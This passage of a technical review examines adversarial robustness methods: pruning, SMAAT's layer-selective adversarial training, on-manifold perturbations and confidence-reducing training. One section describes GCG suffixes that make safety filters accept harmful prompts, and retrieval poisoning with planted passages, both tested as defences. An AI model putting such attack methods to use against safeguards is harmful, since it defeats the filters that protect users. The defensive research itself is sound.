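| Small dense, same number of weights | 49.04% | 44.18% | 76.64% |
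| Flying Bird+, 90% sparse | 50.88% | 49.27% | 79.95% |
| Small dense, same number of weights | 46.81% | 45.48% | 77.13% |

Sparse training reduces robust overfitting. At 90% sparsity, the network ends training with robust accuracy 5.7 points higher than the dense network's. But saving the best checkpoint already avoids most of the loss from overfitting, and when best checkpoints are compared, the sparse network's advantage is 0.6 points at 80% sparsity and disappears at 90%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the best checkpoints of Flying Bird+ were slightly less robust than those of the dense network. The stronger argument for the method is that it reduces computation. Training at 80% sparsity needed 84% fewer arithmetic operations in principle, though hardware has trouble exploiting scattered zeros.

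Overfitting may also explain why the benefit of pruning varies so much between datasets. In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) pruned adversarially trained networks and retrained them adversarially. With 90% of the weights removed, a ResNet18 improved from 14.43% to 17.26% robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, but dropped from 49.40% to 47.09% on CIFAR-10. A compact DenseNet, which had less spare capacity before pruning, dropped from 44.26% to 36.85% on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was measured only against PGD, and the pruned networks had more training than the dense ones, so sparsity may not explain all of the gain on Tiny ImageNet.

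Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the sensitivity of the class scores by the product of the layers' norms. They interpret it as covering the number of non-zero weights, which would correspond to p = 0. But the theorem's conditions allow only p = 2 and p = ∞, so it doesn't show that fewer weights mean more robustness.

### Re-testing pruned networks with AutoAttack

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods, only nine of which came with any AutoAttack results, though a few predate AutoAttack. To compare the methods fairly, they re-ran the 11 with usable code on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, trained 168 pruned networks, and attacked them all with AutoAttack at 8/255.

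Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than the PGD results in the original papers at the same or a similar sparsity. For example, Flying Bird at 90% sparsity scored 50.97% under PGD and 46.49% under AutoAttack. The original papers therefore overstated robustness. The drops are not evidence that pruning does harm, because a dense network also scores lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

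HARP performed best at high sparsity. It learns scores as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to prune each layer. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the dense one, without using adversarial examples. The last two rows give the results of simply removing the smallest weights.

| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Dense original | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
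| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| Flying Bird | (none) | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| PwoA | 49.48% | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| Smallest weights, same sparsity in every layer | (not given) | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Smallest weights, sparsity varies by layer | (not given) | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |

HARP and Flying Bird were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues think this is because both adapt the sparsity of each layer. The last two rows support this explanation, since this change alone adds 6.9 points at 99% sparsity and makes the simplest criterion outperform several elaborate ones.

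Equal sparsity in every layer can do so much damage because it can disable most of the filters in the first layer. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, that layer normally has 64 filters and 1,728 weights. Removing 99% of the weights leaves 17, so at least 47 filters no longer respond to the image. At this sparsity, unstructured pruning creates a bottleneck, and the networks that avoid the bottleneck are more robust.

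The benchmark gives little support to the claim that pruning improves robustness. Among the networks pruned after training, the only one to beat its dense original on CIFAR-10 was a VGG16 that HYDRA pruned to 90% sparsity (43.81% against 42.78%). Pruning did better on SVHN, where HARP raised a ResNet18 from 42.08% to 45.95% at 95% sparsity, but HARP also gave the pruned network extra training. Piras and colleagues base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10 because several methods were hard to train on SVHN. They list no dense original for Flying Bird, so the benchmark does not show whether that method beats a dense network.

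The ranking also depends on the perturbation limit. HARP was the most robust of the three leading methods at small limits, Flying Bird usually led around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger limits.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) try to make the choice of which weights to prune more stable. A small change in the weights' importance scores can swap many weights in or out, so their method first shifts the scores to raise the adversarial loss, then updates them using the gradient at that point. This raised the accuracy of HARP's ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 48.86% to 50.10% at 80% sparsity, and from 42.24% to 42.98% at 99%. HYDRA gained 0.5 to 1.3 points, which is no more than the variation between its runs. The method also applies adversarial weight perturbation during fine-tuning, which may account for some of the improvement.

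In this study's unmodified runs, HYDRA's clean accuracy barely moved between 80% and 99% sparsity, from 80.73% to 80.51%, while its robust accuracy fell from 47.55% to 36.10%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed this loss of robustness. Unmodified HARP at 99% sparsity scored 3.3 points lower here than in the benchmark, with the same architecture, dataset and attack. Training details can evidently matter as much as the choice between two good pruning methods.

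Researchers have continued to claim that sparse networks are more robust than dense ones, mostly based on weaker tests. According to *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning, Cosentino and colleagues found in 2019 that lottery tickets with up to about 96% of the weights removed could outperform the original network under attack. They tested only with a single-step attack and PGD. Others had claimed that an untrained random network contains robust subnetworks. In the benchmark, such subnetworks of a ResNet18 had only 14 to 17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the re-run fell about 15 points short of the original results, so the test may be unfair to the method.

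*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks at 80% sparsity outperform dense ones under single-step attacks and PGD at nearly all of five attack strengths, on two datasets that mix visual styles. The comparison doesn't isolate sparsity, because the dense networks were trained normally while the sparse ones were trained with a method designed to help them handle new styles. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) make the more modest claim that sparse networks remain robust. Their networks have three layers at 99% sparsity, and the connections change after every pass through the data. They tested them on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

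### Whether dimension plays a part

None of the main experiments above directly tests the dimension-based explanation. Guo et al., Sehwag et al., Chen et al. and the benchmark report accuracy at different sparsities, but not the dimension of the activations or of the confident regions before and after pruning.

Most of the indirect evidence instead links a lower maximum representation dimension to lower robustness. The small dense networks in Chen and colleagues' comparison presumably had narrower layers than sparse networks with the same number of weights, and so a lower maximum dimension. They were 2.7 points less robust than Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity and 4.1 points less robust at 90%. In the benchmark, structured pruning lowers the maximum dimension, while unstructured pruning generally does not. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, three of the four methods available in both forms were less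 robust with structured pruning, and the fourth, TwinRep, was slightly more robust. Among those three, HARP's ResNet18 scored 41.59% with structured pruning and 45.40% with unstructured pruning. The structured version was also less accurate on clean images, so a general loss of capacity could explain the difference.

Barsbey and colleagues offer a reason why the two forms of pruning might have opposite effects. A layer's sensitivity to an L∞ attack depends on the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, where a row is the set of weights into one unit. Suppose a layer has 400 inputs and 400 units, and its squared weights add up to 400. If all the weights are equal in size, each row sums to 20. Concentrating the same squared total in four rows, as structured pruning tends to do, raises the sum of each of those rows to 200. Keeping all 400 units but only four weights in each lowers each row's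 sum to 2. The paper's bound also rises when fewer rows dominate and falls when each row is sparser. The example holds the squared total fixed, but fine-tuning may change it.

Pruning should lower the effective dimensionality N, which Khachaturov and Mullins computed from the curvature of the loss. Deleting a weight removes its row and column from the Hessian. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues and its other entries stay the same, this cannot raise N. In practice, pruning and fine-tuning change the other entries too. Chen and colleagues plotted the loss and found it flatter around sparse networks than around dense ones, which would fit a lower N, but they did not calculate N.

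A direct test would start from one adversarially trained network and prune copies of it to the same sparsity, some by removing single weights and others by removing whole filters. It would fine-tune an unpruned copy for as long as the pruned ones, then measure the participation ratio of each layer's activations and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Leavitt and Morcos divided their measure of dimensionality by layer width, but the participation ratio should not be divided this way, because removing dead units would then appear to raise the dimension even though the remaining activations had not changed.

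## Adversarial training that selects layers or directions

Unlike pruning, which changes the network itself, some methods keep the network and the adversarial objective and use dimension to decide where to perturb. For example, SMAAT (Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training) perturbs the layer whose activations have the lowest intrinsic dimension.

### How SMAAT picks a layer

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, start from the common conjecture that training on off-manifold perturbations makes a network more robust, while training on perturbations that stay on the manifold improves its clean accuracy. They reason that a perturbation is more likely to leave the manifold in a layer whose activations use few of the available dimensions.

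The method starts from a trained network.

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activations with the two-nearest-neighbour estimator.
2. Choose the layer with the lowest estimate, or the one nearest the output if several tie.
3. Compute each input's activations h at that layer, and use PGD to find a perturbation δ of h that raises the loss.
4. Train the layers that follow on h + δ with the correct label.

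If g stands for the layers after the chosen one, the objective is

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(h + δ), y) ]

Altinisik and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, language models that turn text into vectors instead of generating text. In both models, the estimated dimension falls with depth, so the rule selects the last layer. The researchers froze everything before it, perturbed the single vector that summarises the text, and retrained only the classifier on top.

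This avoids most of the attack's computation. Adversarial training with P attack steps normally needs about P + 1 passes through the whole network for each update, whereas SMAAT needs about one. That is 25% of the usual computation with three steps and 33% with two. The 2024 text gives the same range and says SMAAT trains about three times as fast as standard adversarial training. The abstract of the conference version, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), instead says that SMAAT cuts GPU time by 25–33%, which would leave 67–75%. The paper's lay summary says the method uses "just a fraction" of the usual GPU time, so the 2024 figure is probably right.

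The geometric argument for the rule is weak in wide layers. In BERT's 768-dimensional layers, a random perturbation would have 98.7% of its squared length outside the manifold's directions if the activations had an intrinsic dimension of 10, and 96.1% if the intrinsic dimension were 30. Nearly every random perturbation would leave the manifold in both cases.

### Results on text classifiers, filters and retrieval

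Altinisik and colleagues tested the classifiers on news topics (AGNEWS), film reviews (IMDB) and business reviews (YELP). Three attacks replaced up to 30% of the words in AGNEWS, and up to 10% in the other two datasets, with similar words. The table gives robust accuracy averaged over the three attacks. FreeLB++ is a form of adversarial training that perturbs the first layer, and TMD is a defence that projects the last layer's activations onto a learned manifold.

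| Model and dataset | Clean, standard | Clean, SMAAT | Robust, standard | Robust, FreeLB++ | Robust, TMD | Robust, SMAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AGNEWS | 94.5% | 94.6% | 34.2% | 47.1% | 58.4% | 73.5% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% |
| BERT, YELP | 97.0% | 97.0% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 35.4% | 75.9% |
| RoBERTa, AGNEWS | 94.7% | 94.6% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 59.7% | 76.9% |
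| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.0% | 93.5% | 3.8% | 18.1% | 59.6% | 72.9% |
| RoBERTa, YELP | 97.9% | 98.0% | 15.7% | 39.9% | 63.6% | 82.6% |

SMAAT's headline gains on AGNEWS, IMDB and YELP are 8.6, 15.7 and 28.8 points for BERT, and 6.0, 5.8 and 19.0 points for RoBERTa. Each figure is the average, across attacks, of SMAAT's lead over the best rival on that attack. On AGNEWS, however, a defence called RSMI resisted one of the three attacks better than SMAAT with both models.

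A second set of tests used safety filters, classifiers that flag harmful prompts before a chatbot answers them. The attack, GCG, appends 20 tokens chosen to make the filter accept a harmful prompt. On AdvBench, a small dataset, filters trained with SMAAT caught 97.5 to 100% of the attacked prompts, while filters trained with standard training or FreeLB++ caught none.

Results varied much more between models on HH-RLHF, a larger dataset. SMAAT caught 96.8% of attacked prompts with RoBERTa but only 51.6% with BERT and 39.5% with the smaller DistilBERT. FreeLB++ caught fewer with each model, at 34.0%, 48.5% and 34.1% respectively. But it was more accurate on clean prompts with BERT and RoBERTa, at 98.6% for both, compared with 95.4% and 94.8% for SMAAT.

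The last test concerned a retriever, which finds passages that help a language model answer a question. An attacker plants passages designed to appear in the results for many questions. With 50 planted passages, the standard retriever kept all of them out of its top ten results for 26.1% of questions, compared with 51.7% for FreeLB++ and 85.7% for SMAAT. Without an attack, recall in the top ten was 36.4% for the standard retriever, 39.6% for FreeLB++ and 34.9% for SMAAT.

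### What retraining the last classifier can change

SMAAT's gains on text classification are surprisingly large for a method that changes only the last classifier. BERT's frozen layers process a replaced word exactly as before, so SMAAT can help only by moving the boundary between classes or changing the classifier's confidence.

Suppose the classifier is linear, with two classes y = ±1 and a score s = w·h + b. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε lowers y·s by ε‖w‖, so SMAAT minimises the average of

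log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖ − y·s))

This favours a boundary that keeps training examples at a distance, which is a reasonable way to gain some robustness. But if every training example is farther than ε from the boundary, multiplying w and b by a large number also lowers the loss, because it makes the classifier more confident without moving the boundary.

Extreme confidence can cause a form of gradient masking. Word-replacement attacks choose replacements by how much they change the classifier's confidence. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the scores of the two classes differ by more than about 17. Most single replacements then leave the computed confidence unchanged, so the attack has no basis for choosing among them. GCG, which relies on gradients, has a similar problem.

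One of Altinisik and colleagues' own tests suggests that this may have happened. They used AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial texts that other researchers had prepared in advance, so the attack needed no signal from the model under test. BERT scored 39.5% with standard training, 42.5% with FreeLB++ and 45.1% with SMAAT. RoBERTa scored 27.5%, 37.1% and 39.6% respectively. SMAAT led FreeLB++ by about 2.5 points, compared with 21 to 65 points in the table above. The tasks are mostly different, so the gaps needn't match, but a difference this large is a reason to doubt the higher figures.

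Researchers could retrain the last classifier with the same learning rate but no perturbation to see how much of the gain remains. They could also divide the class scores by a constant before the attack, which restores normal confidence without changing any prediction.

### Low dimension or closeness to the output

BERT's last layer has the lowest dimension and is also closest to the output, so good results there could be due to either property. Altinisik and colleagues ran two controls.

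In adversarial training at eight depths of BERT on YELP, robust accuracy rose with depth while clean accuracy stayed about the same. Dimension falls with depth in BERT, so it could explain the rise, but any other property that changes steadily from layer to layer could explain it equally well.

The second control is more informative. In vision models and decoder models (language models that generate text, such as LLaMA-2), dimension relative to layer width tends to rise with depth. Training only the last layer of a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, or of LLaMA-2 on a sentiment task, gave about the same robustness as training without any perturbation, so choosing a layer close to the output is not enough to improve robustness.

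However, the vision experiment also changed the kind of attack. PGD can change every pixel and follow exact gradients. It can move an ordinary network's frozen features so far that no new classifier on top could correct the error, and last-layer training would then fail at any dimension. The LLaMA-2 experiment is closer to the BERT experiments because it also uses text, but its architecture and training procedure differ.

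In conference slides from 2025, Altinisik and colleagues add layer-by-layer results for LLaMA-2, BERT and VGG, an image network. They report more robustness from perturbing lower-dimensional layers and better generalization from perturbing higher-dimensional ones. The low-dimensional layers are early in LLaMA-2 and VGG but late in BERT, which is the best evidence that depth alone does not explain the results. However, dimension and depth are closely linked within each network, so the evidence amounts to little more than three observations, one per network.

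One could separate the effect of a layer's dimension from that of its position by lowering the dimension of BERT's last layer. Weight decay might do this, as it did in the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues. If low dimension matters, perturbing the layer should then help more than it did before.

For vision models and decoders, the rule selects the first layer, so SMAAT becomes ordinary adversarial training and saves no computation. The choice of layer depends partly on how one measures dimension. In convolutional networks, intrinsic dimension usually rises and then falls with depth, and it rises steadily only when divided by layer width. However, the formula for choosing a layer compares the undivided estimates. For example, if an early layer has 65,536 units and an intrinsic dimension of 20, and a late one has 512 units and an intrinsic dimension of 12, choosing the lower estimate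 selects the late layer, while choosing the lower ratio (0.0003 rather than 0.023) selects the early one.

### Perturbing the activations of other models

Researchers also train decoder models on perturbed activations, which is usually called *latent adversarial training*. It aims to protect a model without needing examples of the specific attack. The 2025 version of the SMAAT paper cites evidence that decoders become more robust when training perturbs several layers, whereas SMAAT's rule selects only one.

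Apart from SMAAT, no method from 2025 or 2026 appears to use a measured dimension to choose which layer or subspace of a language model to perturb. *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation* examines the related question of how LAT changes the direction in activation space that separates harmful from harmless requests. It warns that a clearer internal representation of refusal could also make attacks on refusal more successful.

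*SAFER* (2025) fine-tunes the layers of a vision transformer that are most prone to overfitting during adversarial training, in order to reduce that overfitting. It reports typical gains of around 5% in both clean and adversarial performance. A fair test of SMAAT's rule should compare it with other criteria like this one and with a random choice of layer.

### Perturbations that stay on the data manifold

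SMAAT relies on the idea that on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations have different effects. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested it with two kinds of attack. The ordinary attack changes pixels. The on-manifold attack uses a generative model with an encoder, which turns an image into a short code z, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. It looks for a small change ζ to the code that makes the classifier f fail:

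max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with every coordinate of ζ between −0.3 and 0.3

The resulting image should look natural, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. It counts as an adversarial example only if the original label is still the most probable, because a classifier that labels a 5 as a 6 is not wrong if the image has really become a 6. To prevent such changes of class, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model for each class. These models are imperfect, so some images lie slightly off the true manifold.

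They also measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold. On a synthetic dataset of letters, where they knew the manifold exactly, the point on it nearest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, which means the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

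Random noise would give nearly the same result. EMNIST images have 784 pixels, so a random perturbation has at most 6.4% of its squared length in the directions spanned by 50 neighbours, and its distance from the flat surface they span is about 97% of its length. The measurement shows that attacks are not strongly concentrated in directions along the manifold, but it does not show that networks are unusually weak in the other directions. Support for such a weakness comes more from theory, such as that of Haldar and colleagues.

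The two kinds of training affect accuracy differently. An on-manifold adversarial example is essentially an ordinary test error that an attacker has searched for, so training on such examples works like adding well-chosen data. Stutz and colleagues report that it improves clean accuracy. They also found that, for a fixed network, adding training data improved clean accuracy without changing robustness to ordinary attacks, so there is little reason to expect on-manifold training to protect against pixel attacks.

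Ordinary adversarial training on images mostly uses off-manifold perturbations. For this kind of training on CIFAR-10, Altinisik and colleagues cite a gain of about 40 points in robust accuracy and a loss of about 8 points in clean accuracy. For encoder models on AGNEWS, they cite gains of about 10 points in robust accuracy and 1 point in clean accuracy. They attribute the difference from images to perturbations at the first layer that stay closer to the manifold. In their own experiments, FreeLB++ improved clean accuracy over standard training on AGNEWS and IMDB but lowered it on YELP, by 1.4 points for BERT and 0.9 for RoBERTa, so the conjecture holds for four of the six model and dataset pairs.

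Dual-manifold adversarial training (2020) combines the two approaches by perturbing both the latent code of a generative model and the pixels. This is a sensible response to the results of Stutz and colleagues, since training on one kind of perturbation can't be expected to provide the benefits of training on the other.

### Aligning a classifier with a diffusion model

A generative model can also guide adversarial training without producing the perturbations. Robust classifiers often train on synthetic images from diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal activations.

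During adversarial training, the classifier receives the attacked image, while a frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with a little noise and the correct label. A small extra network maps the classifier's features to the diffusion model's feature space, and training rewards a high cosine similarity between the two:

total loss = adversarial loss − 1.2 × similarity

The extra network and the diffusion model are needed only during training, which takes about 4% longer on the CIFAR datasets and 13% longer on ImageNet. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet.

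| Dataset and network | Synthetic images | Clean, without alignment | Clean, with alignment | Robust, without alignment | Robust, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 89.18% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 93.17% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% | 95.13% | 71.31% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 68.34% | 69.85% | 35.72% | 36.27% |
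| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 76.30% | 54.34% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 76.86% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

Clean and robust accuracy both improve in every row, which is unusual for a change to adversarial training. But robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy changes by at most 1.3 points in any row, and in the first it goes from 65.3% to 64.7%. Alignment seems mainly to help the network classify more clean images correctly, and about the same share of those remain correct under attack. This resembles the benefit of on-manifold training more than that of a specific defence against perturbations.

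The effect of alignment depends on the target model. Huang and colleagues tried replacing the diffusion model with a classifier that had the same encoder architecture and was trained on noisy images. With one million synthetic images, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62.62% with the classifier as the target, 64.09% with the diffusion model and 63.35% without alignment. When they aligned to features from DINOv3, MAE or CLIP on ImageNet, training collapsed within a few passes over the data.

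Diffusion features alone are not a sufficient defence. An earlier method, which trains a classifier on frozen diffusion features, had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0% under AutoAttack. The method adds random noise to each input, and when Huang and colleagues used an attack that averages over this noise, robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

### More robustness with more dimensions

Huang and colleagues also measured how many feature dimensions each network uses. They computed the principal components of the features on clean images, projected the features onto the first K components, and passed the result to the final classifier. The smallest K that preserves 99% of the original clean accuracy is the *classification dimension*. They then projected the features of attacked images in the same way and recorded which K gave the highest robust accuracy.

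| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Components needed for clean accuracy | Components that maximise robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 14 | 9 |
| With alignment | 42 | 22 |
| With synthetic images | 11 | 11 |
| With synthetic images and alignment | 15 | 23 |

Synthetic images and alignment both make networks more robust, but synthetic images lower the classification dimension from 14 to 11, while alignment raises it from 14 to 42, or from 11 to 15 when the training data include synthetic images. Higher robustness therefore does not require a lower representation dimension, at least by this measure. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated networks because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect, although alignment also changes which features the network learns.

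It is also relevant to the sparse-autoencoder results of Gorton and Lewis, which a lower effective dimension could have explained. Alignment made the activations easier for sparse autoencoders to reconstruct, even though the classifier needed more components. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because the classification dimension counts the components the classifier needs and does not measure how the variance is spread.

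In an example network, robust accuracy rose and then fell as Huang and colleagues added components. They suggest that attacks make disproportionate use of the less important components, which would be a reason to remove them. But from their description, they seem to have attacked the full network and applied the projection afterwards. An attacker who knew about the projection could concentrate on the components that remain. The PCA defence of Bhagoji and colleagues and MeanSparse both looked stronger than they were until researchers adapted their attacks to them. The projection is useful for studying where ordinary attacks act, but the higher robust accuracy is not an established gain until an attack on the projected network confirms it.

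## Training experiments that shrink the confident region

SMAAT and the other methods that choose where to perturb all start from real inputs. If Salvatore and colleagues are right that high-dimensional confident regions cause adversarial examples, training should also make networks unsure about inputs that no person would recognise. The most direct way to do this is to penalise the confident region's dimension in the training loss. Three searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no paper that does this, though one may exist elsewhere on the web.

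The closest experiments are older and had a different goal, which was to stop networks from giving confident answers about images unlike their training data.

### Low confidence around noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that almost any ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident when its input is multiplied by a large enough number. Such a network is linear within each of finitely many regions, and a ray from the origin eventually stays inside one of them. From there, the class scores change at constant rates, so the fastest-growing score's lead increases without limit. The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values cannot exceed 1, but ordinary networks are often confident about noise images anyway.

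Their remedy is adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), which minimises

E[ L(θ, x, y) ] + E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3 of log(highest class probability at z + δ) ]

Here x is a real image with label y, and z is a noise image. The second term is smallest when every class gets the same probability. Half of each batch is noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. A 40-step PGD attack searches around each noise image for the point where the model's confidence is highest. A simpler version, CEDA, skips this search and lowers confidence at the noise images themselves.

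The table gives the average probability of the most likely class on CIFAR-10, where 10% is the minimum.

| Training | Test error | Test photographs | Noise | Noise under attack | Photographs under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.87% | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CEDA | 8.87% | 94.6% | 10.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 8.44% | 94.8% | 10.0% | 11.2% | 63.3% |

ACET lowers the network's confidence throughout a large box around each noise image without reducing clean accuracy. Points in the box can be at a squared Euclidean distance of up to 276 from the image, about 90 times what the customary 8/255 limit allows. During training, ACET searches the box for points where the network is most confident. CEDA trains on noise images without this search and fails under attack, which shows that the search is necessary.

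ACET helps much less with photographs. The attack on photographs had a limit of 0.1, about three times the customary one, and ACET's confidence on the attacked images was still 63.3% on average. A clean photograph received higher confidence than an attacked one only about half the time. On CIFAR-100, confidence was higher on attacked photographs (86.3%) than on clean ones (72.8%). Hein and colleagues measured confidence and detection but not robust accuracy, so these results do not show how often the predicted label stayed the same under attack.

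ACET also lowered confidence on some unfamiliar photographs, but not on those that look most like CIFAR-10. On SVHN's house numbers, a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 80.0% with ordinary training and 26.3% with ACET. On CIFAR-100 images it was 76.4% with both. Nobody seems to have measured the participation ratio of an ACET network's confident regions. It may well be lower than an ordinary network's, because a search that starts from noise would have to travel further. But this is uncertain, because ACET trains on blurred noise, while Salvatore and colleagues start their searches from unblurred noise.

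### Low confidence around other photographs

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, did measure robust accuracy. Their method, RATIO, combines ACET with adversarial training on real data:

E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ εᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + λ · E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ εₒ of L(θ, z + δ, uniform) ]

The label "uniform" gives every class the same probability. For CIFAR and SVHN, z comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small web photographs, and εₒ is 1. None of these experiments uses noise for z.

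The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column measures how well the network's confidence separates test images from unfamiliar ones. It gives the probability that the network is more confident on a test image than on an image from another dataset that an attacker has changed by up to 1 in Euclidean length. Outlier exposure lowers confidence on the web photographs without attacking them.

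| Dataset and training | Clean | Robust, L₂ 0.5 | Robust, L∞ 8/255 | Separation under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 12.7% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 90.8% | 70.4% | 30.6% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 37.7% | 83.6% |
| SVHN, ACET | 97.8% | 28.8% | 4.0% | 96.0% |
| SVHN, adversarial training | 94.4% | 68.1% | 27.6% | 51.1% |
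| SVHN, RATIO | 94.3% | 68.4% | 28.2% | 97.5% |

ACET's 52.3% on CIFAR-10 is the best evidence that low confidence elsewhere can protect real images, since training never attacked a CIFAR-10 image. But the web photographs it did attack resemble CIFAR-10 photographs, and a network that learns to ignore small changes to one probably ignores them on the other. ACET reached only 28.8% on house numbers, which look quite different from web photographs.

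Similarity can't be the whole explanation. On a subset of ImageNet grouped into broad animal classes, the unfamiliar images were photographs from the remaining ImageNet classes, yet ACET had a robust accuracy of 6.2% at an L₂ limit of 3.5. Adversarial training reached 47.7% and RATIO 49.2%. (These robust accuracies are all multiples of 1/512, so they probably come from 512 images, and the gap between the last two could be chance.)

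The SVHN results are more direct evidence on the causal question. Adding the second term to adversarial training made the network far less confident about unfamiliar images (separation rose from 51.1% to 97.5%) but barely improved its resistance to attacks on house numbers (robust accuracy rose from 68.1% to 68.4%).

RATIO did better on CIFAR-10. When Augustin and colleagues halved the L₂ limit used on real images, RATIO matched the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the full limit and had 2.7 points higher clean accuracy. The method is useful, but the gain may come from the extra photographs. They suggest that seeing more images reduces overfitting. A fair control would add the same photographs to adversarial training, with labels predicted by another network.

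ACET was also hard to train. On CIFAR-10, the attack in the inner loop seemed to fail partway through training a ResNet50, so the ACET row comes from a smaller ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, training failed even with the ResNet18. Any penalty that relies on a search inside the training loop could have this problem.

### Robust near photographs, confident about noise

Robustness near photographs and low confidence near noise can also occur separately, as Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, found. Their method, CCAT, trains on attacked images but asks for less confidence the further the attack has moved the image. The target gives the correct class a weight of

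(1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

and spreads the rest evenly over all classes. At a tenth of the perturbation limit the weight is 0.35, and at half the limit it is 0.001. The network then rejects any input whose confidence is below a threshold. Each network gets its own threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

The next table gives two failure rates on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.03. Robust error is the error rate on attacked photographs that pass the threshold. The last column is the share of noise images that an attack can push past the threshold. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and the LID detector is the one by Ma and colleagues that Athalye and colleagues broke.

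| Network | Robust error, photographs | Noise accepted after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Adversarial training | 59.9% | 72.5% |
| TRADES | 43.5% | 76.2% |
| CCAT | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| LID detector | 99.0% | 0.1% |

The LID detector rejects nearly all noise images but protects almost no photographs from attack. TRADES has the lowest error on photographs but accepts three-quarters of the noise images. On MNIST, with a perturbation limit of 0.3, adversarial training has a robust error of 1.7% and accepts all the noise images. A network can therefore resist most attacks on real images even when every noise image is close to an input that it classifies confidently, at least by this definition of confidence.

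That definition matters for Salvatore and colleagues' comparison of 18 networks, which used one threshold for all of them. With a separate threshold for each network, ordinarily and adversarially trained networks accept similar amounts of attacked noise. These separate thresholds are lenient because nearly all correctly classified photographs must pass, so the result doesn't rule out a larger difference at each network's typical confidence. But it makes it more likely that part of the original trend reflects robust networks' generally lower confidence.

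CCAT also shrinks the confident region more than the hypothesis requires. It trains the model to give almost uniform predictions on photographs perturbed halfway to the limit, which a person would still recognise easily. Its robustness comes from rejecting such images, whereas ordinary robust accuracy requires the model to classify them correctly.

The low confidence also makes CCAT hard to test. On SVHN, the best single attack produced a robust error of 23.6%, but combining seven attacks with 84 restarts raised it to 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the same combination raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%. An attack that only maximises the loss is a poor test of a network that can give low-confidence predictions, so Stutz and colleagues also maximised the confidence in a wrong class.

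### Certified low confidence and energy-based training

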